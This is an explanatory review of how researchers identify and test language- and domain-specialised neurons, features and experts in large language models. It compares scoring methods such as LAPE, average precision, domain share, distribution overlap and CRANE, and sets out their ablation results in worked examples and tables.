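# Domain specialisation of components inside large language models

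## What does it mean for part of a language model to be specialised?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles Chinese news, French novels, Python programs and biology exam questions with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In most models, no engineer assigns parts of the network to particular kinds of text, yet researchers find parts that are active mainly on one kind. Domain specialisation is the usual name for this pattern. A *domain* is any kind of text that a study treats as one class, and a *component* is any internal part that researchers can examine on its own.

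Domain specialisation is a topic in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's output from its internal workings. It also matters in practice, because if a model's ability in French depended on dedicated components, an engineer could strengthen them, remove them or copy them into a smaller model. Whether such components exist depends partly on what "specialised" means, and papers use the word for quite different findings.

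### Inside one layer

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers of the same design. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the original token vector plus the output of every earlier layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*.

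A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that in "the keys to the cabinet" the plural of "keys" can reach the position where the model has to predict a verb. The feed-forward block then works on each position by itself. In current models it usually has a gated form. For an input vector x, its output is

h = (act(xW₁) ∗ xW₃) W₂

The matrices W₁ and W₃ map x to a longer vector, the hidden layer. The function act leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and ∗ denotes multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. W₂ then maps the result back to the size of the residual stream.

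A *neuron* is one coordinate of the hidden layer. Neuron j has a gate value from W₁ and a linear value from W₃. Their product is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the neuron's output vector (row j of W₂) goes into the residual stream. The block's output is the sum of these contributions, which is why it makes sense to talk about a single neuron. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives this sum for the ungated version. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

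The units used here are coordinates of the hidden layer rather than of the residual stream, because act works on each hidden-layer coordinate separately. The residual stream's coordinates have no special standing, since one could rotate the stream, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a Llama model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were coordinates of the hidden layer than when they were coordinates of the block's output.

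Papers differ in when they count a neuron as active, so two studies that both report "French neurons" may have counted different things. Tang and colleagues call a neuron active if its gate value is above zero. Suppose the gate's input is 2, which the common function SiLU turns into a gate value of 1.76. The neuron's activation is this gate value times its linear value. If the linear value is 0.5, the activation is 0.88. If it is −0.5, the activation is −0.88, and the neuron pushes the residual stream the opposite way. If it is 0, the neuron contributes nothing but still counts as active. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) instead averages the absolute value of the activation, which would be 0.88, 0.88 and 0 in these three cases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two units, one for each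 sign, because strong positive and strong negative activations respond to different input directions.

### Features and experts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to obtain units that are not built into the model. It encodes an activation vector as a longer vector in which only a few entries can be nonzero, then rebuilds the original from those entries. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses a version whose encoder keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Researchers hope that this sparsity makes each entry stand for one recurring pattern in the text. Each entry corresponds to a fixed direction in the model's activations, called a *sparse autoencoder feature*. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, and an account in terms of features misses whatever the autoencoder fails to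 rebuild.

Experts are larger, and engineers put them there on purpose. A *mixture-of-experts model* replaces the single feed-forward block of a layer with many parallel ones, typically 8 to 128. A small matrix Wᵣ, the *router*, scores all of them for each token, and only the k experts with the highest scores do any work:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts, with g(x) = softmax(Wᵣx)

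Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. With 64 experts and k = 8, 56 experts stay idle on any given token. An "expert" need not specialise in a subject, because the router normally learns its choices in training without being given a list of topics. Each expert is a feed-forward block with its own neurons, so researchers can look for specialisation in both experts and neurons within the same model. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) score a neuron inside an expert by multiplying its activation by the router's weight and by the length of the neuron's output vector, because a large activation changes little if either of those is tiny.

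### Selective, necessary, separable

A neuron that fired on 40 per cent of French tokens, 5 per cent of Spanish ones and 2 per cent of English ones would be *domain-selective* for French, meaning more active on French than on the other domains in the comparison. Researchers can establish this by running text through the model and counting how often the neuron fires. Tang and colleagues turned such counts into a widely used score, LAPE, which is low when a neuron fires mostly on one or two languages.

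To find out whether the model's French also depends on the neuron, researchers have to intervene. In an *ablation*, they switch a component off and measure what changes. Usually they set its activation to zero, so that 0.88 becomes 0. Some use the component's average activation instead, because a zero may put the later layers into a state that ordinary text never produces.

Researchers measure the damage by how well the model predicts text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, the *negative log-likelihood* of that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats. Researchers average this over a text, and lower is better. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average. An average of 1.39 nats gives a perplexity of about 4, the same as guessing uniformly among four tokens. The two scales are easy to confuse. Adding 0.69 nats to the average doubles the perplexity from any starting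 point, but adding 4 points of perplexity doubles it only if it started at 4, and is a 10% increase if it started at 40.

A component is *domain-necessary* if ablating it harms performance in one domain more than in the others. The comparison between domains matters because removing any large set of neurons can do some general harm. For the same reason, Armstrong and colleagues subtract the damage caused by removing a random set of the same size.

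Ablating the invented neuron might leave the loss on French unchanged, because several other neurons write almost the same vector. The neuron would then be selective for French without being necessary for it. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) object on these grounds to naming neurons after the language they fire on. When they zeroed the neurons that LAPE identifies for English in LLaMA-2 7B, the model's score on MMLU, a large English multiple-choice exam, went from 45.79 to 45.76 per cent. Tang and colleagues had measured perplexity instead and found clear damage in the languages whose neurons they ablated, so whether neurons appear necessary may also depend on the test.

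Suppose instead that the neuron has no such backup, and that ablating it raises the model's loss by 0.10 nats on French, 0.04 on Spanish and nothing on English. (These figures are far larger than one neuron would normally produce; experiments tend to ablate hundreds or thousands at once.) The loss rises most on French, so the neuron is French-necessary. But removing it to get rid of French would also damage Spanish. Two domains are *separable* only if they use disjoint components, and French and Spanish both use this neuron. In a real case, Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the neurons they had identified for Chinese and Japanese were the same. When they switched off the Chinese set in LLaMA-2 70B, the average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, and the rating of its Japanese answers fell from 2.86 to 2.31.

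The reverse inferences fail too. A neuron could fire equally often on every language but affect performance only on French, and two sets of neurons could have no neurons in common even though the model needs neither set.

Separability is also a matter of degree, and the overlap between two sets is hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each domain in six mixture-of-experts models. Sets from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent of their members, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Sets from two samples of the *same* domain shared only 58 to 74 per cent, so part of any difference between domains comes from sampling. Disjoint sets also don't have to be in different places in the model. Zhang and colleagues call a model modular only if neurons with the same function also fall into a common group.

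### Why a clean division would be surprising

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. A network may need to represent more features (here, properties of the input, such as "this word is a surname") than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called *superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Superposition causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others, but this does little harm if the features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

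Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

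This suggests that neurons should mix domains. A neuron that handled both French verb endings and Python brackets would cause little confusion, because the two almost never occur at the same token, whereas French verb endings and French articles often occur together and would be confused if they shared a neuron. Lasy and colleagues make this argument about experts, and expect each expert to cover a mix of unrelated narrow topics. However, the activation function act works on each neuron separately, which somewhat favours features that line up with single neurons. The theory does not settle which effect is stronger in a large model.

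Recent measurements suggest that neurons are more useful units of analysis than the theory's reputation would imply. With an improved way of estimating each neuron's influence, Arora and colleagues accounted for verb agreement almost completely with about 200 neurons, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate a whole feed-forward block. Neurons were about as specific as the transcoder's features on the inputs that activated them most strongly, but clearly less specific over the full range of activation. This could matter a good deal for domain studies, because a count of every activation above zero includes the weak ones, where neurons are most mixed. A neuron that responds strongly only to French may appear unspecialised because it also fires faintly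 on everything else.

### What counts as a domain

"Domain" has no agreed definition. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls it an overloaded term. In practice it can cover topic, genre, style, medium and language. Studies of specialisation have the same problem, because the domains they compare differ in different ways. Chinese and English use different scripts, so their tokens already differ when they enter the model. French and Spanish share most of an alphabet but differ in vocabulary and grammar. Biology and physics questions may differ only in topic.

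It is not always clear which of these an experiment has affected. Tang and colleagues switched off LLaMA-2 70B's neurons for Simplified Chinese, then asked it a question in that language. The one answer they print mixes Traditional characters with English phrases. Much of the text is still Chinese, so part of the damage seems to have been to the script, though this is a single example.

Text format is another complication. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and found the two almost independent. Their normalised mutual information was about 0.10, on a scale from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for identical ones. A study that compares only biology exam questions with plain code listings varies both topic and format. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of format alone by holding content or language fixed. The neuron sets for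 multiple-choice and free-generation text shared 35 per cent of their members on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for two samples in the same format.

Whether a study finds specialisation may depend on its choice of classes. Armstrong and colleagues sorted exam questions into four subject groups and found no neuron with a strong preference for any of them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, sorted 46 tasks by the mental faculty they call on (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning, physical reasoning) and found largely distinct neurons for each. But Armstrong's team ranked neurons by activity, while Han's ranked them by estimated effect on the answer, so the choice of classes may not fully explain the different results.

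## How is a component's preference for a domain measured?

To measure a neuron's preference for a domain, researchers have to reduce its activations on each domain's text to a score. They disagree about whether that score should reflect how often the neuron fires, how strongly it fires, or the full distribution of its activations.

### How often a neuron fires

Most studies of natural languages use language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Tang and colleagues computed it from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.

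1. For each neuron and each language k, find the fraction of tokens on which the neuron's gate value is above zero. This is the activation probability pₖ.
2. Divide each pₖ by the sum of the neuron's activation probabilities over all languages. The results, qₖ, add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of these shares, LAPE = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. It is zero if the neuron fires on one language only. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often on all of them.
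4. Leave out neurons that are not very active in any language, and keep those with the lowest 1% of scores.

For example, a neuron might fire on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Dividing each of these activation probabilities by their sum, 0.75, gives shares of 0.80 for French and 0.067 for each of the other languages. The entropy of these shares is 0.72 nats, against a maximum of 1.39 for four languages.

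A neuron that fires on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.05% of the others has the same shares as the neuron at 60%, and so the same LAPE, because step 2 discards the overall level of activity. A neuron this quiet probably does little for French, and in a small corpus its few firings could be noise. Tang and colleagues therefore added an activity threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B the threshold was 0.515, so the neuron at 60% would pass and the one at 0.6% would not. A selected neuron is labelled as specific to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold, which may be more than one.

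For LLaMA-2 70B, the method identified about 23,000 neurons. Only 836 were specific to English, while the other six languages had between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish). The seven counts add up to about 34,500, so each neuron was assigned to about 1.5 languages on average.

The total is 23,000 because the rule selects about 1% of all neurons, and it would do so even in a model where none had a strong preference. The division among languages is more informative, especially the low figure for English. Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data.

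They also tried other ways of choosing neurons, and judged each by whether switching off one language's set harmed the model mainly in that language. One method took every neuron that fired on more than 95% of a language's tokens. It doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that fires on nearly everything qualifies for every language. Another computed the entropy from mean activations instead of activation probabilities, but switching off its Indonesian set also harmed the model in Spanish. They also compared weights before and after fine-tuning on a single language, but found no clear pattern by language.

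*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) both apply LAPE to sparse autoencoder features as well as neurons. Counting a component as active when its value is above zero arguably suits features better, because they are exactly zero most of the time. A neuron's gate value is almost never exactly zero, and the line between slightly positive and slightly negative values is less meaningful.

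### How well a neuron identifies a language

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a classifier. They took 500 short texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. To score a neuron for French, they measured how well that average separated the 500 French texts from the other 2,500.

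The score is *average precision*. The texts are ranked by the neuron's output, highest first. For each French text, we take the fraction of texts ranked at or above it that are French, and the score is the average of these fractions. For example, if two of six texts are French and they rank first and third, the fractions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A neuron that ranks every French text above all the others scores 1. In Kojima's set-up, where one text in six is French, a neuron whose output is unrelated to language scores about 0.17.

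A neuron can also score below 0.17, down to about 0.09, if its activation is lowest on the French texts. Its low activation then identifies French just as reliably as high activation would. Kojima and colleagues therefore took the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each language. As with LAPE, the number of neurons is chosen in advance. They count 1.36 million neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, nearly four times Tang's figure, so they must be including units outside the feed-forward hidden layer.

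They report that the sets for any two languages overlap by less than 5%, which seems to conflict with the quarter that Chinese and Japanese shared in Tang's results. Part of the difference comes from the scores, because average precision favours neurons that single out one language, while LAPE also admits neurons shared by two. Suppose a neuron fires equally on Chinese and Japanese and never on anything else. Its average precision for Chinese is only about 0.5, because half the texts at the top of its list are Japanese, so it has little chance of making the top 1,000. Its LAPE is low, at 0.69 out of a possible 1.95 with seven languages, so it can still qualify under that score.

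The overlaps between languages are small but above chance. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, two random sets of 2,000 neurons would share about 18, while the sets for two languages shared between 21 and 93. French and Chinese had the largest overlap, which is hard to explain by how the languages are related or written, while Japanese and Chinese shared just 27. In LLaMA-2 7B, Japanese and Chinese overlapped more than other pairs, so the overlap depends on the model as well as the score.

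### How strongly a neuron fires

Armstrong and colleagues used a simpler score, the *domain share*. They divided a neuron's average absolute activation on one domain, M_d, by the sum over the K domains:

share_d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_K)

Their domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 in each. They counted a preference as strong if the largest share exceeded 0.60. If the other three shares are equal, the neuron has to be more than 4.5 times as active on its preferred domain as on each of the others. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded this threshold in the three models they tested. A fixed threshold is more informative than a rule that takes the top 1%, because that rule always selects some neurons, even if none has a strong preference.

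But they then ablated a different, larger group of neurons. For each of the four domains, they took the top 2% of neurons by share, or roughly 8% of all neurons across the domains. Most of these cannot have passed the 0.60 threshold.

The sets barely overlapped. No two shared more than 0.3% of their combined members, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 1%. An overlap below chance suggests that the score itself keeps the sets apart. A neuron's shares must add up to 1, so a high share for Spanish leaves little for Chinese. A neuron with equal shares for both can reach at most 0.50 in each, and will tend to rank below neurons with a high share for one language. The low overlap is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it appears.

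Domain share has two other weaknesses. Because it takes absolute values, a neuron at +0.5 on French and −0.5 on everything else appears to have no preference. It also divides by the total, which discards the level of activity, as LAPE does. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% most active neurons, which respond strongly to everything, but set no minimum activity level.

### Comparing whole distributions

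*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) objects that counting values above zero throws away most of the information. A neuron might be positive on every token of every language but much higher on Japanese, which the count would not show. Another might be mostly positive on six languages and mostly negative on English. If it fires on 60% of tokens in the six and 5% in English, its LAPE is 1.84 out of a maximum of 1.95, so it looks like a neuron with no preference. LAPE picks out neurons that fire mainly on a few languages, so it misses neurons like this one, which are off for only a few.

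The alternative uses the full distribution of a neuron's gate values in each language, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For each pair of languages they computed the *overlap coefficient*, the area that lies under both curves:

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the probability density of gate value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method then splits the languages into two groups, minimising the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. The smaller group becomes the neuron's candidate languages, and the neuron qualifies if that largest overlap is in the lowest 1% across the model. For example, if Chinese and Japanese overlap by 0.9 with each other but by at most 0.2 with any other language, the method assigns the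 neuron to both Chinese and Japanese.

The new method changes the results for English and Chinese in particular. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE identified 61 English neurons and the new method identified 188. Of those 188, 70% had a negative average gate value on English text, while the group's average was clearly positive on the other languages. Many of these "English neurons" therefore become less active when the text is English. The small number of English neurons in Tang's results may be partly due to the score, and not only to English needing fewer neurons. The results for Chinese changed in the opposite direction. Only 27 neurons were specific to Chinese alone, and 93% of the Chinese neurons were shared with other languages, most often Japanese.

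To compare the methods, the researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured the rise in loss (negative log-likelihood). On Wikipedia text, the loss on the intended language rose 4.9 times as much per neuron as it did for LAPE's neurons. The gap was widest for English, where the loss rose by 1.47 nats, compared with 0.004 nats for LAPE's set.

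However, the size of this advantage depends a good deal on the intervention. When the researchers instead set activations to zero, as Tang and colleagues do, the English effect fell from 1.47 to 0.011 nats, because these neurons are already near zero on English text. With zeroing, LAPE's sets did more damage in Chinese (0.28 against 0.006 nats) and Japanese (1.72 against 0.83), though they were also much larger. Over all seven languages, the advantage per neuron was about 2.4 times with zeroing, rather than 4.9.

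The distance the neurons are moved does not explain the larger effect under averaging. The researchers checked this because the method picks the neurons whose values differ most between languages and the test then moves them by that difference, which could make the result circular. When they moved randomly chosen neurons equally far, measured in each neuron's own standard deviations, the damage was only about 1% as large.

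The two methods also chose largely different neurons. Only 989 of LAPE's 4,587 neurons were among the 2,972 that the new method assigned to single languages. Those 989 were the most selective by far. Replacing their activations harmed the intended language about 200 times as much as other languages. For LAPE's remaining neurons, the ratio was about 5. Some of these may be neurons that the new method assigned to groups of languages, which would lower the ratio without making them useless.

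LAPE also depends on reading the gate value rather than the full activation. In every layer of the two models tested, the full activation is positive on almost exactly half of all tokens, so the activation probabilities are all close to 0.5 and their entropy differs little between neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing neurons by the full activation cut the selectivity of LAPE's sets by about 80% and that of the distribution-based sets by 29%. This favours the newer, distribution-based method in practice, because later layers receive the full activation and not the gate value alone.

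### What happens when the comparison changes

All four scores compare domains with one another, so a neuron's score can change with the choice of domains even if the neuron stays the same. For example, the earlier neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 5% of English, Chinese and Vietnamese ones might also fire on 50% of Italian tokens. It would then look specific to French only because the study left out Italian.

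| Score | Without Italian | With Italian |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 0.72 (maximum 1.39) | 1.11 (maximum 1.61) |
| Domain share for French, if strength follows frequency | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Average precision for French | close to 1 | lower, as Italian texts mix with French ones |
| Grouping by overlap | French alone | probably French and Italian |

Some of the rise in LAPE comes from adding a fifth language. Even if that language were unrelated and the neuron fired on 5% of its tokens, LAPE would still rise, to 0.91. The labels can also be misleading, since at a threshold of 0.515 LAPE would label the neuron French but not Italian, although it fires on half of all Italian tokens.

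Real models seem to contain many such neurons. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) ran LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set, and Dutch shared 250 with Afrikaans. If the researchers had left out Danish, many of the neurons it shares with Swedish could have been mistaken for specifically Swedish ones. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports similar overlaps in another model between Indonesian and Malaysian and among Romance languages. It also reports overlap between Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which are unrelated but all scarce in models' training text. A shared neuron therefore isn't always a sign that languages are related.

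When the total number of selected neurons is fixed, adding a language can also leave fewer places for the others. In Gurgurov's results, 1,492 neurons were specific to Tibetan. If the quota was 1% of the model's neurons, as in Tang's method, that is about a third of the total, and without Tibetan many of those places would have gone to neurons for other languages. Counts of "French neurons" from studies with different language lists are therefore not comparable.

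Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, criticise LAPE for this dependence on the comparison set. They ran it on two lists, Tang's seven languages and English plus nine languages of India. Only English appears in both, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of adding one related language. They also propose scoring each language separately, by counting how often a neuron's activation exceeds the 90th percentile. (As printed, their formula takes the percentile from the same neuron in the same language, which every neuron would exceed on a tenth of tokens. They presumably mean a percentile over a wider set of activations.) This score doesn't change with the list of languages, but it has the same weakness as Tang's fixed cut, since a neuron that is highly active on everything scores well for every language. Dependence on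 a comparison set seems to me part of what "selective" means rather than a flaw to remove, so a study can only state which set it uses.

### When the texts differ in more than language

A score can also reflect differences between corpora other than language. Armstrong and colleagues took their English from Wikipedia articles, their code from a set of short Python exercises, and their Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translated sentences. A neuron that responds to encyclopaedic prose would get a high English share from these texts, even if it did not respond to English conversation. The comparison between Spanish and Chinese is less affected by this problem, because both come from the same collection.

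Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia for every language, which keeps the genre roughly constant but not the topics, since each edition has its own articles. Kojima and colleagues came closest to matching content across languages by drawing every language's texts in equal parts from the same two multilingual datasets, one of paraphrases and one of translations.

The distribution-aware study provides some indirect evidence that its neurons do not merely track the topics common in one Wikipedia edition. It chose the neurons on Wikipedia text and then also tested them on FLORES+, a set of sentences translated into many languages, so topic and genre are the same across languages. The damage stayed concentrated on the intended language, and the advantage over LAPE was slightly larger than on Wikipedia, at 5.4 times per neuron. The test does not separate a language from its script, though, because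 a translation into Japanese changes both.

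## Does a model need the neurons that prefer a language?

A neuron that fires mainly on French text may or may not affect how well the model handles French. Researchers have tested this by ablating single neurons and, later, sets of neurons. Their results conflict, partly because of the tests they chose.

### Single neurons for French and German

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for language neurons with *sparse probing*. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a property of a text, such as being in French, from the activations of only a few of a model's neurons. Limiting a classifier to one neuron shows which neuron best identifies the property. They applied this method to Pythia, a series of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found a neuron that fires on French text and on little else, apart from French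 names and similar words in other languages.

They then set the neuron to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8%, while the loss on other languages hardly changed. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. Larger models may therefore use more neurons to process a language, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

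In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied one neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that separates German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, here the share of "German" classifications that are correct, and *recall*, the share of German cases the neuron detects.) When they fixed the neuron's activation at its average for English text, the model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

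The neuron can affect the model's prediction directly or by changing what later layers do. To separate the two effects, Quirke and colleagues first recorded the later layers' activations during a normal run. They then ablated the neuron while holding the later layers at those recorded values, so any remaining damage had to be direct. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact but gave the later layers the values they take when the neuron is ablated.

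The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. Directly, it makes common German tokens more likely and barely changes the probability of common English ones. Indirectly, it activates later neurons that respond to particular German sequences and make their next tokens more likely. In a simplified example, a later neuron responds to the first two tokens of a common three-token German sequence. Those tokens add 2 to its input, the German neuron adds 3, and a fixed offset subtracts 4. With both signals, the input is +1 and the later neuron fires. With only the tokens the input is −2, and with only the German neuron it is −1, so the later neuron stays off. The same letters in an English text would therefore not trigger a German continuation.

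Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 three-token sequences of this kind. This figure is not typical, because Quirke and colleagues picked sequences that depend on the neuron. Early in training, the model could already predict these sequences without the neuron. It came to rely on the neuron only later, and its predictions barely improved as a result. Quirke and colleagues suspect that this change reduces interference from superposition.

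One study found 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training, and ablated them one at a time. Most ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss in German or the other language tested. Many of the neurons detected German only briefly before training changed their role. Others may have had backup neurons that could do the same job, which is why most later studies ablate a language's neurons together.

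### The damage matrix

Once researchers have a set of neurons for each language, they can ablate one set at a time and test the model in every language. The results form a *damage matrix*, with a row for each ablated set, a column for each tested language, and the harm done in each cell. If every set mattered only to its own language, all the harm would lie on the diagonal.

A row shows whether disabling a set of neurons harms its own language more than others, but a language that the model knows poorly may suffer from almost any damage and stand out in every row. A column shows whether a language suffers more from the loss of its own set than from the loss of other sets, but a large set may look important just because of its size.

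Tang and colleagues built such matrices from the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. They divided these neurons by language, so each row shows the effect of removing far fewer than 1% of all neurons. In LLaMA-2 70B, for example, the Chinese set is about 0.2% of the total. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing a language's set raised perplexity mainly in that language, and results were similar in other model families. The main exception was that removing either the Chinese or the Japanese set also harmed the other language. When they enlarged the French set in the 70B model by selecting up to 10% of all neurons instead of 1%, the damage to French grew, and Spanish was the only other language to suffer much.

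They also had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Ablating the Chinese set, as mentioned earlier, lowered the Chinese rating from 4.30 to 2.46. Ablating random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The following matrix gives the drop in rating for each set, compared with random ablation:

| Set ablated | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
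|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **1.72** | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | **1.72** | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | **1.34** | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | **0.79** | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | **1.58** | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | **1.15** |

Each language's rating falls most when its own set of neurons is ablated, but a set doesn't always harm its own language most. Ablating the Spanish set harmed French more than Spanish, and ablating the Vietnamese set harmed French more than Vietnamese. On average, ablating a set lowered its own language's rating by 1.38 points and each other language's by 0.62. The ratings are noisy (random ablation *raised* the Indonesian rating by 0.26), so small differences mean little, but the damage clearly spreads further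 than separate language modules would suggest.

Measuring loss can give a much cleaner result. Armstrong and colleagues ablated the neurons that prefer each language and subtracted the damage caused by random ablation. In three newer models, loss rose by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats on the language those neurons prefer, and by almost nothing on the other languages.

### Damage to exam scores

Le and Li use exam questions to find out which neurons a model needs for a language. Their method, CRANE, chooses neurons by how much they contribute to the model's output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output's score among the neurons that produced it, working back layer by layer towards the input. The shares in each layer add up to the same total. Repeating this for many texts gives each neuron a distribution of these shares, called relevance values R, in each language.

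CRANE then looks for neurons whose distribution has high *kurtosis* in one language compared with the others:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few are extreme. A neuron with a relevance of 0 on 99 texts and 10 on the hundredth has a kurtosis of about 98. If it had a relevance of 10 on half the texts and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis would be 1, the lowest possible. The score therefore favours neurons that matter greatly to a few texts over those that contribute steadily to all of them. It also ignores scale, since replacing 10 with 0.001 in these examples would change nothing. Le and Li treat it only as a way to find candidates, and rely on ablation to show which ones matter.

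They zeroed the sets in LLaMA-2 7B and tested it on MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and the Vietnamese part of Belebele, a reading comprehension test. All three are multiple-choice. For comparison they ablated LAPE's sets and random sets, and they state that all the methods had the same budget of neurons. The table shows how many percentage points each score fell:

| Set ablated | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
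|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 |
| Random, English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.127 |
| Random, Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.060 |

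LAPE's sets hardly changed any score. The last column is Le and Li's summary of how well a set harms its own language and spares the others. For a target language with an original score S, let Δ be the drop in that language and Δ′ the largest drop in any other, counting gains as zero:

precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ′)  
recall = Δ / S  
LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For CRANE's Vietnamese set, the Vietnamese score fell by 0.1489 from 0.3722, and the largest drop in any other language was 0.1062, in English. Precision is the Vietnamese drop divided by the sum of the two drops, or 0.1489 / 0.2551 = 0.58. Recall is the Vietnamese drop divided by the original Vietnamese score, or 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.40. The resulting LangSpec-F1 is 0.475.

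This is the best result in the table, but the English score also fell by more than ten points. The result looks worse after allowing for guessing, which scores about 25% on tests with four options. The Vietnamese score fell to 22.3%, so the model did no better than guessing. But English also lost about half of its margin over guessing, and Chinese about two thirds. LangSpec-F1 doesn't reflect this because it is calculated from raw scores. A set that reduced Vietnamese to guessing and did no other harm would score 0.49, barely more than CRANE's set.

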